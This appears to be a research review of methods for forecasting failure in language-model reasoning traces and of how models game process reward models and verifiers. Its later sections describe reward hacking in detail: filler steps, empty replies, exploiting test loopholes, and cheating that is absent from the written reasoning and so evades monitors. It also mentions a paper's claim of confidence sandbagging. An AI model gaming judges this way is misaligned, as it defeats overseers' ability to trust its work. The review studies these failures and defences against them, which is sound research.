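A predictor can rank traces well, give accurate probabilities on average, and still miss most of the traces that fail. The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained on final outcomes had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.024 on new problems for Qwen3-8B. But at the last step of the reasoning, it gave 78% of the failed traces at least an even chance of being right.

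Both can be true because about 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct, so a calibrated predictor with no information about a trace would give it a 0.83 chance of being correct. A failing trace has to look quite unusual to score below 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more correct traces.

### Wrong traces that look sound

Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations from points along each failed trace. They call a prefix recoverable if it, or any later prefix of the same trace, had a measured success rate above 10%. This gives three kinds of failure:

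- A *capability gap* was never recoverable, even from the bare question.
- A *PIT* was recoverable at first and became unrecoverable partway through.
- A *near miss* was still recoverable at its last measured prefix but ended with a wrong answer anyway.

A failure counts as missed if the probe's final score is 0.5 or higher:

| Kind of failure | Share of 8B failures | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
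|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| PIT | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

An ideal forecast would rank near misses above PITs, because at the last prefix a near miss still has some chance of success and a PIT has almost none. The probe tended to do the opposite, and for the 8B model it scored a randomly chosen PIT above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. Perhaps this is because a PIT has usually converged on its wrong answer by then, so its ending resembles that of a successful trace.

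Another probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on measured success rates, scored the PIT higher only 40% of the time. The two probes differed in more than their labels, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

Much of the gap in miss rates between PITs and near misses disappears with controls. Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for trace length, the position of the answer, difficulty, and the highest success rate measured anywhere along the trace. The gap fell from 35 to 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model, and from 22 to 3.7 points for the 4B model. They had decided beforehand to count only differences above 8 points as an effect, so only the 8B result qualifies.

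The categories also depend on the token budget. Each continuation could use at most 4,096 tokens, while the original traces had about 16,000, so some problems classed as capability gaps may just need a longer solution.

#### Finding the step where a trace was lost

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to find the step at which a PIT became unrecoverable. The probe read the finished trace, which should be easier than detecting that step while the model is still writing. For the 4B model, it placed the step within two steps of its true position in 46.3% of cases. A rule that always guessed the same fraction of the trace's length was that close in 46.9% of cases, and it was more accurate than the probe in all ten training runs.

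The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training schemes, so the hidden states probably contain a little information about the location. Noisy labels, each based on only a few continuations per prefix, and a padding error may have obscured more of it. The padding error meant that the probes often read the hidden state too early, sometimes from the wrong step.

The outcome probe also barely responded to the critical step. For the 8B model, its forecast there was only half a percentage point lower than at steps in similar positions. But the success rate was usually low already, so even an ideal forecast often had little room to fall.

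Failing traces can also read differently from one another. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) studied logic problems in which a model has to decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula. Failing traces gradually narrowed into repetitive checking when the formula could be satisfied, but when it couldn't, the models had chosen the wrong procedure. A detector built on such patterns gave useful early warnings for some models but not for others.

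### Right answers from shortcuts

A model can also get an answer from a hint and then write reasoning that seems to derive it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, produced such traces in three ways with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. For mathematics, the set-ups were:

- The prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number, which was the correct one.
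- During training and testing, each question's index number was its answer.
- During training, the checker also accepted any multiple of 5.

With hints, a trace counted as a shortcut if the model got the answer right with the hint and wrong without it. With the flawed checker, a trace counted as a shortcut if that checker accepted the answer but a sound one rejected it.

A forecast of success for a hinted trace is correct when the hint is accurate but wrong when the hint is missing or misleading, and the written derivation may not show the difference. A predictor trained on a flawed checker's verdicts would learn to expect acceptance even when the answer is wrong.

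Zhang and colleagues forced an answer after every reasoning step and measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were over the first answer token. On shortcut traces, confidence tended to be high from the start. On the others, it rose gradually. These are the AUROCs for telling the two apart, for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics:

| Signal, tracked over the trace | Professor's hint | Index number | Flawed checker |
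|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the forced answer | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Agreement among eight forced answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Model's estimate that its answer will pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| Model's numerical confidence rating | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |

Problem difficulty can't easily explain the early confidence, because the shortcut traces came from problems that the model failed without help, and harder problems should delay confidence. The first signal was weaker on code problems, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.77, possibly because it uses only the first token of the answer and code answers are longer.

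The models often reported lower confidence on shortcut traces. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as sandbagging, meaning that the models deliberately understated their confidence. A more ordinary explanation is that the models couldn't solve these problems unaided, so low confidence in their own work would be reasonable.

Early confidence alone is a poor warning sign of a wrong answer, because models also settle early when they know the answer, as Boppana and colleagues found on general-knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging questions, so a monitor on a mix of easy and hard questions would probably raise many more false alarms.

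### Prefixes that contain planted errors

Most probes learn from text that the model wrote itself. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone inserts an error into that text. In tasks that required Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make several calls to software tools, GPT-4o-mini rewrote one earlier turn to be plausible but wrong, leaving the turn being judged unchanged. Probes on hidden states lost much more accuracy than probes on attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each part of the earlier text.

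The hidden-state probes were less accurate when the error was further back. On ToolBench, one of the two sets of tasks, they were right about 85% to 90% of the time when the error was in the previous turn, and 60% to 68% when it was seven or more turns earlier.

Kim and colleagues suspected that hidden-state probes partly measure whether a turn fits the text before it. In ordinary traces, fit is a good guide to correctness because a turn that fits sound reasoning is usually sound. After an error, however, a turn that continues the mistake fits better than one that corrects it. In a test comparing these two kinds of turn, the hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, while the attention probe scored well above it. A forecast based on a hidden-state probe would therefore fall when the model corrected itself.

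The test may exaggerate the effect. According to the paper's main text, both kinds of turn followed a corrupted prefix, but according to its appendix, the wrong turns followed clean ones. If the appendix is right, a probe that only detected the corrupted prefix would score the repairs lower, even if coherence had no effect on its scores. The comparison with identical turns doesn't have this problem, and hidden-state probes lose accuracy there too.

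Kim and colleagues' remedy is a second small classifier that receives both the hidden-state score and the attention patterns, and trains on clean and corrupted prefixes. On ToolBench, it reached an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.765 for a simple hidden-state probe. It also worked on kinds of error left out of its training, with AUROC at most 0.025 lower than when training included them. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the errors, so the classifier may have learned something about that model's style.

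These experiments used a small model, tool calls and another model's mistakes. It is still unknown whether probes favour coherence as strongly after a reasoning model's own errors in mathematics.

### Failures that another attempt could fix

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* that the text of a failed trace is the wrong basis for judging whether trying again would help, because it contains only the tokens the model chose. Two failed traces can read the same even if the model nearly chose the right token in one and gave it almost no probability in the other.

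One intervention mixes the scores that a fine-tuned model and the original model it was trained from give each token. If the fine-tuned model scores a wrong token 1 unit of log-odds above the right one, and the original model scores the right one 3 units above the wrong one, then with weights of 0.7 on the fine-tuned model and 0.3 on the original, the right token leads by $0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.2$. Resampling at the usual settings can't change which token ranks first, although it can still pick the second-ranked token by chance.

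Islah and colleagues studied 1,423 code, school arithmetic and graduate-level science problems that small models (mostly Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters) had failed at least once. They used three summaries of the token probabilities in the failed attempts to choose which intervention to try next. Across all the problems, this rule rescued 37.3% of attempts, compared with 37.2% for plain retries.

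The headline gain comes from a subset of 528 problems, where the rule rescued 28.5% and retrying rescued 16.3%. But a problem joined this subset only if retries mostly failed and some other intervention did at least five points better, so the selection favors almost any alternative to retrying. Choosing interventions at random gained 10.2 points over retrying, compared with 12.2 for the rule, so using the failed traces to choose added only about two points. You can't tell whether a new problem belongs to the subset without trying the interventions.

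Islah and colleagues also asked models to explain their mistakes in words and revise. This method did better than plain retrying in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three. The experiment tests whether a model can use its own text to repair a failure, not whether a reader could tell that the failure is repairable.

Subhnil and colleagues tested this more directly by trying to distinguish capability gaps from PITs using one finished wrong trace per problem. Classifiers that used the question, its difficulty, the trace's text and its token probabilities reached an AUROC of at most 0.62 for the 4B model and 0.67 for the 8B model. A classifier that used internal activations reached 0.67 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model. Simple classifiers can evidently extract some information from the text about whether a failure was avoidable, but not much. A strong language model might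 extract more.

### Runs that never finish

Some traces fail because they never reach an answer. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. They did this twice:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that finished | 56.5% | 62.0% |
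| Accuracy when finished | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy when unfinished | 11.5% | 6.6% |

The 6.6% is five of 76 traces. Oladri and colleagues attribute these successes to memorized answers. A simpler possibility is that their grading software, which searches the text for an answer, found a correct one in unfinished reasoning.

Going by the average lengths, unfinished traces used about 65% of all tokens in the first run and 56% in the second, so even a moderately good early warning would be valuable.

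Linear probes on hidden states after 50 to 300 tokens only weakly predicted whether a trace would finish, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62. A baseline that used repetition and the model's uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.60. The average difference was 0.035 (p = 0.063).

Even these scores are probably too high, because Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value. With this many traces, a probe with no predictive power would then average about 0.53, or about 0.58 if they did this separately in each of their five test groups.

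An AUROC of 0.61 separates finishing from non-finishing traces poorly. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that rejected 5% of the traces that would finish would reject only about 11% of those that wouldn't.

The number of runaway traces may also be inflated, since the experiment always took the most likely token. DeepSeek advises against this for these models because it can cause repetition. Rerunning the experiment at the recommended temperature of about 0.6 would show how many of these failures come from the sampling settings. Predicting later in the trace should also be easier, since loops are hard to recognize before anything has repeated.

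### From detecting an error to correcting it

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to fix models' reasoning using the signal in their hidden states that it is failing. They conclude that this signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their probe predicted errors by Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 with an AUROC of about 0.95 from the finished trace. For the four other models tested on new problems, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.85. After the first step of reasoning, the 3B probe reached 0.79. When models rated their own confidence, they averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

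They then tried four ways of using the signal on the 3B and 7B Qwen models:

- **Steering.** Removing the probe's "error" direction from the hidden states during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- **Selection.** The probe chose the best of 12 attempts. For the 3B model this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For the 7B model it gave 70%, compared with 72% and 75%.
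- **Revision.** Always asking the model to revise its answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the answer really was wrong raised it by 1 point.
- **Patching.** Blending in hidden states from a correct trace in equal parts reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

A failed patching experiment is only weak evidence that the signal plays no causal role, because replacing much of a model's internal state with the state from another text can disrupt everything else the model is doing.

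Selection, by contrast, doesn't intervene in the reasoning. At least one of the 12 attempts was correct on about 90% of problems, so selection would have succeeded if the probe could recognize correct attempts. It failed because the probe couldn't. The probe's high AUROC was measured on one trace per problem, so it can reflect differences in difficulty between problems, which probably explains the failure.

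Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing attempts at the same problem. In their table, the scores of right and wrong attempts differ by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, which corresponds to within-problem AUROCs of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. The paper's text gives a higher range. For a distilled reasoning model, the difference was reversed, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

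The signal can still be enough for monitoring, even if it mostly reflects how difficult the problem is. A monitor only has to predict failure, and software can then stop the trace or pass the problem to a stronger model.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that auditing the written reasoning is unreliable, because errors are invisible in the text. Their evidence is that a word-count classifier scored 0.59 on the first step, while the probe scored 0.79. But a word-count classifier is a very weak test of whether errors can be detected from the text, and in Kirin's logic experiment a fine-tuned language model working from the text did about as well as the probe.

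Diagnosing a failure helps somewhat more than only detecting it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compared plain retries with retries that included a diagnosis, on 1,068 failures by a model with an average accuracy of 27.8%. The diagnosis raised the recovery rate from 15.1% to 18.5%, but the same method recovered only 12.3% on the test set.

The study's explanation is that most failures leave little to repair. Only 32.9% of the failed traces contained a demonstrably false equation, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step. So at most 16% had a sound beginning followed by a false equation. The true share of repairable traces could be higher, because a trace can also go wrong through a misreading or a bad plan even if all its equations are true.

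In Yuan and colleagues' revision test, even a perfect alarm gained just one point, because the only response was to ask the same model to try again. The gain could be much larger if the flagged problems went to a model that can solve them.

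## Whether models could learn to game a judge of partial reasoning

Most of the tests so far used traces from models whose training never involved the judge's score. *Reward hacking* means gaining a high score from a judge without doing what the score was meant to measure. The judge here can be any critic, verifier or probe that scores unfinished traces, and three kinds of pressure can lead to hacking:

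- Someone samples many traces and keeps the ones with the highest scores.
- Training uses the score as a reward, so the model becomes more likely to write high-scoring text.
- The model knows or infers that its reasoning will be judged and writes with the judge in mind.

Small models have repeatedly gamed judges that supplied their training reward. Using a judge only to select among outputs causes milder problems. The evidence about models that anticipate a judge is indirect.

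### Choosing among samples

Selection can only return text that the model already writes sometimes. If wrong traces that the judge scores highly make up a share $p$ of all samples, the highest-scoring of $N$ samples is one of them with probability at most $Np$. Suppose these traces outscore all others. If they make up one in a thousand samples, the highest-scoring of 1,024 is one of them 64% of the time. If they make up one in a million, the figure is 0.1%.

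Using a judge to choose among many solutions can work well in practice. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B PRM on human step labels and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions that a 7B DeepSeek model generated for each MATH problem. This gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single solution. A judge that ranks poorly can do harm with far fewer samples, as ReasonEval-7B did when it chose among 64 attempts.

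Selection becomes training if developers then fine-tune the model on the traces they kept.

### Training on the score

Training has no such limit, because each update makes high-scoring text more common and the next samples come from the updated model. When Cheng and colleagues used the same PRM as a reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding up its step scores in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25, after about 12,800 responses. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

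Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, about one problem in 30. With Qwen's 7B PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. A 1.5B model can barely solve AIME problems anyway, and they did not run a comparison that rewarded correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that the scores became meaningless, but not how much useful learning the PRMs prevented.

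When trained with Skywork's PRM, the model wrote elaborate reasoning that was wrong. This PRM estimates the chance of success, so its high scores were wrong too. When trained with Qwen's PRM, the model answered every problem with the same sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. This PRM detects errors, and a sentence with no mathematics in it contains no errors, so the high score was accurate but useless as a measure of progress.

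To see what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's traces on AIME 2025 without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They attribute 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) to style. Some of that drop might come from the rewording itself, and they don't report rewording the untrained model's traces to check. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning either, because accuracy on the training problems hardly changed.

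They also searched directly for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. This search worked very well against the smallest PRM but failed against Qwen's.

Ordinary tests of a PRM may not predict how well it resists gaming in training. When Tiwari and colleagues corrupted the numbers in a problem or added false assumptions to a solution, Qwen's PRM lowered its scores much more than Skywork's 7B PRM did. But in training, Qwen's was the PRM whose reward reached its maximum within 100 steps.

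#### A score that rises while success falls

The same divergence appears in agents. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3B Llama model to complete household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, using a PRM fitted to 10,000 earlier runs. The model's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the PRM's score on validation tasks kept rising.

#### Later and milder hacking

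*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two PRMs trained on the same solutions, one with human step labels and the other with a 14B language model's own judgements. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the human-labelled PRM as its only reward, it started giving empty or nearly empty replies around iteration 30. With the unsupervised PRM, it started hacking the reward around iteration 100, and its replies still made sense. For example, when asked to solve $|2n-7| = 3$, it correctly wrote down the two cases and stopped.

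Two models specialized for mathematics showed no hacking under the unsupervised PRM in 532 iterations, while both hacked the human-labelled one.

The difference seems to come from the labels, because a third PRM, trained in the ordinary way on labels from the unsupervised one, also didn't lead to empty replies. Instead, the policy put its whole solution into one long step. The example solution is correct, so this doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, but a step-by-step judge then has only one step to score.

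#### Which flaws training exploits

Only some errors in a judge lead to hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4B models to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked an action. The task isn't mathematical, but software can calculate exactly which facts mattered to each decision. One flawed judge didn't penalize irrelevant facts, so the model trained on it padded its explanations with them. The judge's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

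Random errors only weakened learning, and a language model judge did no harm. The judges that did harm overrated something the policy could easily do more of. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that, for a 1.5B model trained on language model judges, training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy sometimes produces the behaviour and the judge rewards it. An audit before training therefore has to sample from the policy as well as test the judge.

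### Scores, changes in scores and minimums

Some of these habits follow from how training combines the scores. For example, suppose one trace is long and ends with a wrong answer, and the judge scores all twenty of its prefixes at 0.9. Another is short and ends with a right answer, and the judge scores its three prefixes at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The table shows each trace's total reward when the judge supplies every value, and when the judge's scores are followed by a final value of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.

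| Reward | Wrong trace, judge only | Right trace, judge only | Wrong trace, true outcome last | Right trace, true outcome last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 18.0 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 2.8 |
| Sum of changes | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the reward is the sum of the scores, the wrong trace gets ten times as much as the right one, or over six times as much if the true outcome is also counted. A right answer adds only slightly more reward than one extra confident step, so adding steps is the easier way to gain reward.

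Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw a model game a process reward model (PRM) when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, using the true outcome plus the sum of PRM scores as the reward. The model wrote increasingly many short steps, some only a single word or an emoji, and did worse than when trained on the true outcome alone. One response received a total of 146. The empty steps they show scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, so even when a PRM gives filler low scores, adding more of it can still raise the total reward.

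Rewarding changes removes that incentive. If $\Phi_t$ is the judge's score after step $t$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = \Phi_T - \Phi_0,$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Twenty more steps at the same score add nothing.

In the table, the right trace earns more under this rule even when the judge supplies the last value, but only because the wrong trace started at 0.9 and had no room to rise. Suppose both traces attempt the same problem, and training measures changes from the judge's score for the question alone, say 0.5. The wrong trace then earns 0.4 and the right one 0.2. If the last value is the true outcome instead, the wrong trace earns −0.5 and the right one 0.5. Rewarding changes keeps the model from earning more by writing longer traces, but a convincing wrong answer can still earn reward unless the last value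 is the true outcome.

#### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. If you add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the best policy stays the same, however bad the function $\Phi$ is. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which was 1 in the example. They also proved that no other kind of added reward for transitions has this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

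*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, $\Phi$ must be zero at the final state. With $\gamma = 1$, the total reward is then $R - \Phi(s_0)$, where $R$ is the true outcome and $s_0$ is the question. The scheme where the true outcome supplies the last value gives the same total. Since $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every attempt at a question, the judge can't change which attempt earns more.

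The guarantee doesn't cover every reward built from differences in a judge's score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) starts the score at zero at the question, so the differences add up to the judge's score for the complete response. That total varies between attempts, and a biased judge can still favour incorrect ones unless another part of the reward prevents it.

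The guarantee also applies to the best possible policy, which a short training run may never reach. It requires training to credit each step with all the rewards that follow. If training credits a step only with the immediate change in the judge's score, the judge's errors become part of the training signal, as a critic's errors do when $\lambda = 0$. Rewards based on process advantages carry the same risk if the advantage estimates are wrong.

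Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. One bases rewards on the differences between neighbouring steps' scores, except for the last step, which is rewarded according to the true outcome. The other subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so it penalizes poor steps without rewarding good ones. Both made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

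#### Counting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues instead treat a trace as only as good as its worst step. They replace each step's score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

where a small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With this change, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM scores alone raised its average over the five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on true outcomes. Runs that used the PRM needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

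Hacking still appeared around step 270, when the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so its scores can't reflect that nothing will follow.

Models probably learn to give very short, harmless replies partly because the reward is the lowest step score, which an extra step can lower but never raise. This fits the empty replies and single steps in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, which uses this rule, and the single sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' model learned to produce when they used the lowest step score from Qwen's PRM as the reward.

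### Writing with the judge in mind

A model can learn all of these habits even if it has no information that a judge exists. If it can also infer what a judge checks, it could adapt to a judge that was not used in its training.

The closest evidence comes from coding. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained open models with up to 32 billion parameters on programming problems, using rewards from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. In their main experiments, on a 14B Qwen model, they regularly asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model became able to answer these questions before it started cheating often. It could explain a loophole from around training step 103, and frequent cheating began around step 164.

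Its written reasoning also changed. When given solutions that passed the tests but didn't solve the problem, the model acknowledged that they were wrong 11% of the time at step 40 and 74% at step 200. But about a third of the loopholes it could explain when asked never came up in its written reasoning, so a monitor that looks for mentions of the tests would miss them.

At step 180, when about 40% of the model's solutions were cheats, Beigi and colleagues made copies of it and changed the evaluator without telling the model:

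- **Closing two of the three loopholes.** Cheating moved to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of cheats after 60 more steps.
- **Using the complete tests.** Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When questioned, the model could still explain the loopholes about as well as before.
- **Returning to the flawed tests.** After 80 steps on the complete tests, the model was cheating in 25% of its solutions again within 22 steps. It had originally taken 164.

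Good behaviour under an accurate evaluator therefore didn't mean the model had lost the ability to cheat. The quick relapse is not very surprising, since 80 steps of training may have changed the model only slightly.

These evaluators ran finished programs, and the models learned about them from many rounds of reward. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would shape its partial reasoning for a judge it has only been told about.

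None of the training experiments in this section used a frontier model. The ones that used PRMs on mathematics trained policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts, but that isn't a measurement of hacking. A stronger policy might find more flaws in a judge, or it might earn more of its reward by solving the problems. We can't tell from these results which effect would be larger.

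### Probes as rewards

Training can also use a score read from the model's activations. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested this in coding tasks where the model could rewrite the program that graded it. The method measured signs of shortcut-taking in the activations and penalized suspicious attempts before each update. This suppressed cheating more robustly than changing the activations while the model was writing.

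The same weights produce both the text and the activations, so training could lower the penalty by making the model behave better or by changing how its activations represent the shortcut so that the probe no longer detects it. A probe can also lose accuracy simply because the model has changed. Wu and Tang's experiment was about detecting cheating, so it doesn't show whether a probe that forecasts correct answers would stay accurate when used as a reward.

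### Defences and their limits

#### Anchoring to real outcomes

Cheng and colleagues got their best model by combining PRM scores with true outcomes on a tenth of the problems. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 53.3%, and training stayed stable. Without AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, the gain shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.6, so the stability is the stronger evidence.

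*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* didn't find that stability, though it used the same training method and the same share of true outcomes. Adding true outcomes didn't reliably delay hacking, and with the human-labelled PRM and a 1.5B model, hacking started earlier than without them. A larger share of true outcomes, or a heavier weight on them, might have worked better.

True outcomes also can't make up for a badly designed sum of scores. Cheng and colleagues' run with summed scores collapsed at step 25 even though it used true outcomes on a tenth of the problems, and Gao and colleagues' model learned to write filler even though its training used them on every problem.

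A stricter version counts the process reward only if the final result is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one such method for code, Posterior-GRPO. In the earlier example, the long wrong trace would get no reward. But if the method adds up step scores, a padded correct trace still gets more reward than a concise one.

The answer checker can have flaws too. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, with the weight on process rewards doubled, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365.

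#### Retraining the judge

Like a critic, a PRM can be retrained as the policy changes. Choudhury collected 10,000 runs from each new policy, retrained the PRM on them, and trained the next policy. Success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then to 85.8% and 88.1%. Each round needs fresh runs with known outcomes, and hacking can still develop between rounds. Beigi and colleagues' results suggest a further limit, because closing some loopholes only moved the cheating to the one that remained open.

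Retraining the judge also affects the shaping guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard result no longer applies directly if $\Phi$ changes along with the policy, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the result also holds for changing potentials. A practical solution is to keep the judge fixed while it scores each batch, so that the intermediate scores still cancel within every trace.

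#### Keeping a judge out of training

A judge that isn't used to supply the reward can reveal when the training judge's scores are no longer informative, but only if the two make different mistakes. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, and all of their scores kept rising during training, so comparing them didn't reveal the problem. Judges that measure different things may work better together. If a policy writes an empty sentence to pass an error detector, a good success estimator should give it a low score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with complementary strengths but didn't test the idea.

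A guarantee based on held-out data doesn't solve the problem either, because training against a verifier changes the runs it has to judge. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes this point. Repeatedly using the spare judge to pick the best checkpoint also puts it under selection pressure.

#### Spot checks with sampled continuations

The most direct check is to compare the judge's forecasts with the success rate of continuations sampled from the current policy. One continuation per prefix is enough to detect a large failure. If the judge gives each of 50 prefixes a score of 0.9, about 45 of the continuations should succeed. With a true success rate of 4%, about two would.

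Rare gaming is harder to detect. If one in 20 of the prefixes that the judge scores at 90% is hopeless and the others really do have a 90% chance, the average success rate falls only to 85.5%. You would need about 180 prefixes for that difference to reach two standard errors. Checking the highest-scoring prefixes is more efficient, because gaming should be concentrated there. But a noisy judge tends to overestimate the prefixes it scores highest even when no model is gaming it, so you also need to measure the gap between score and success rate before training, as a baseline.

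Spot checks need problems with known answers, and they test whether the final answer is correct rather than whether the reasoning is sound. They would catch elaborate wrong solutions and empty replies, but not a correct answer reached through a shortcut or padded with useless steps.
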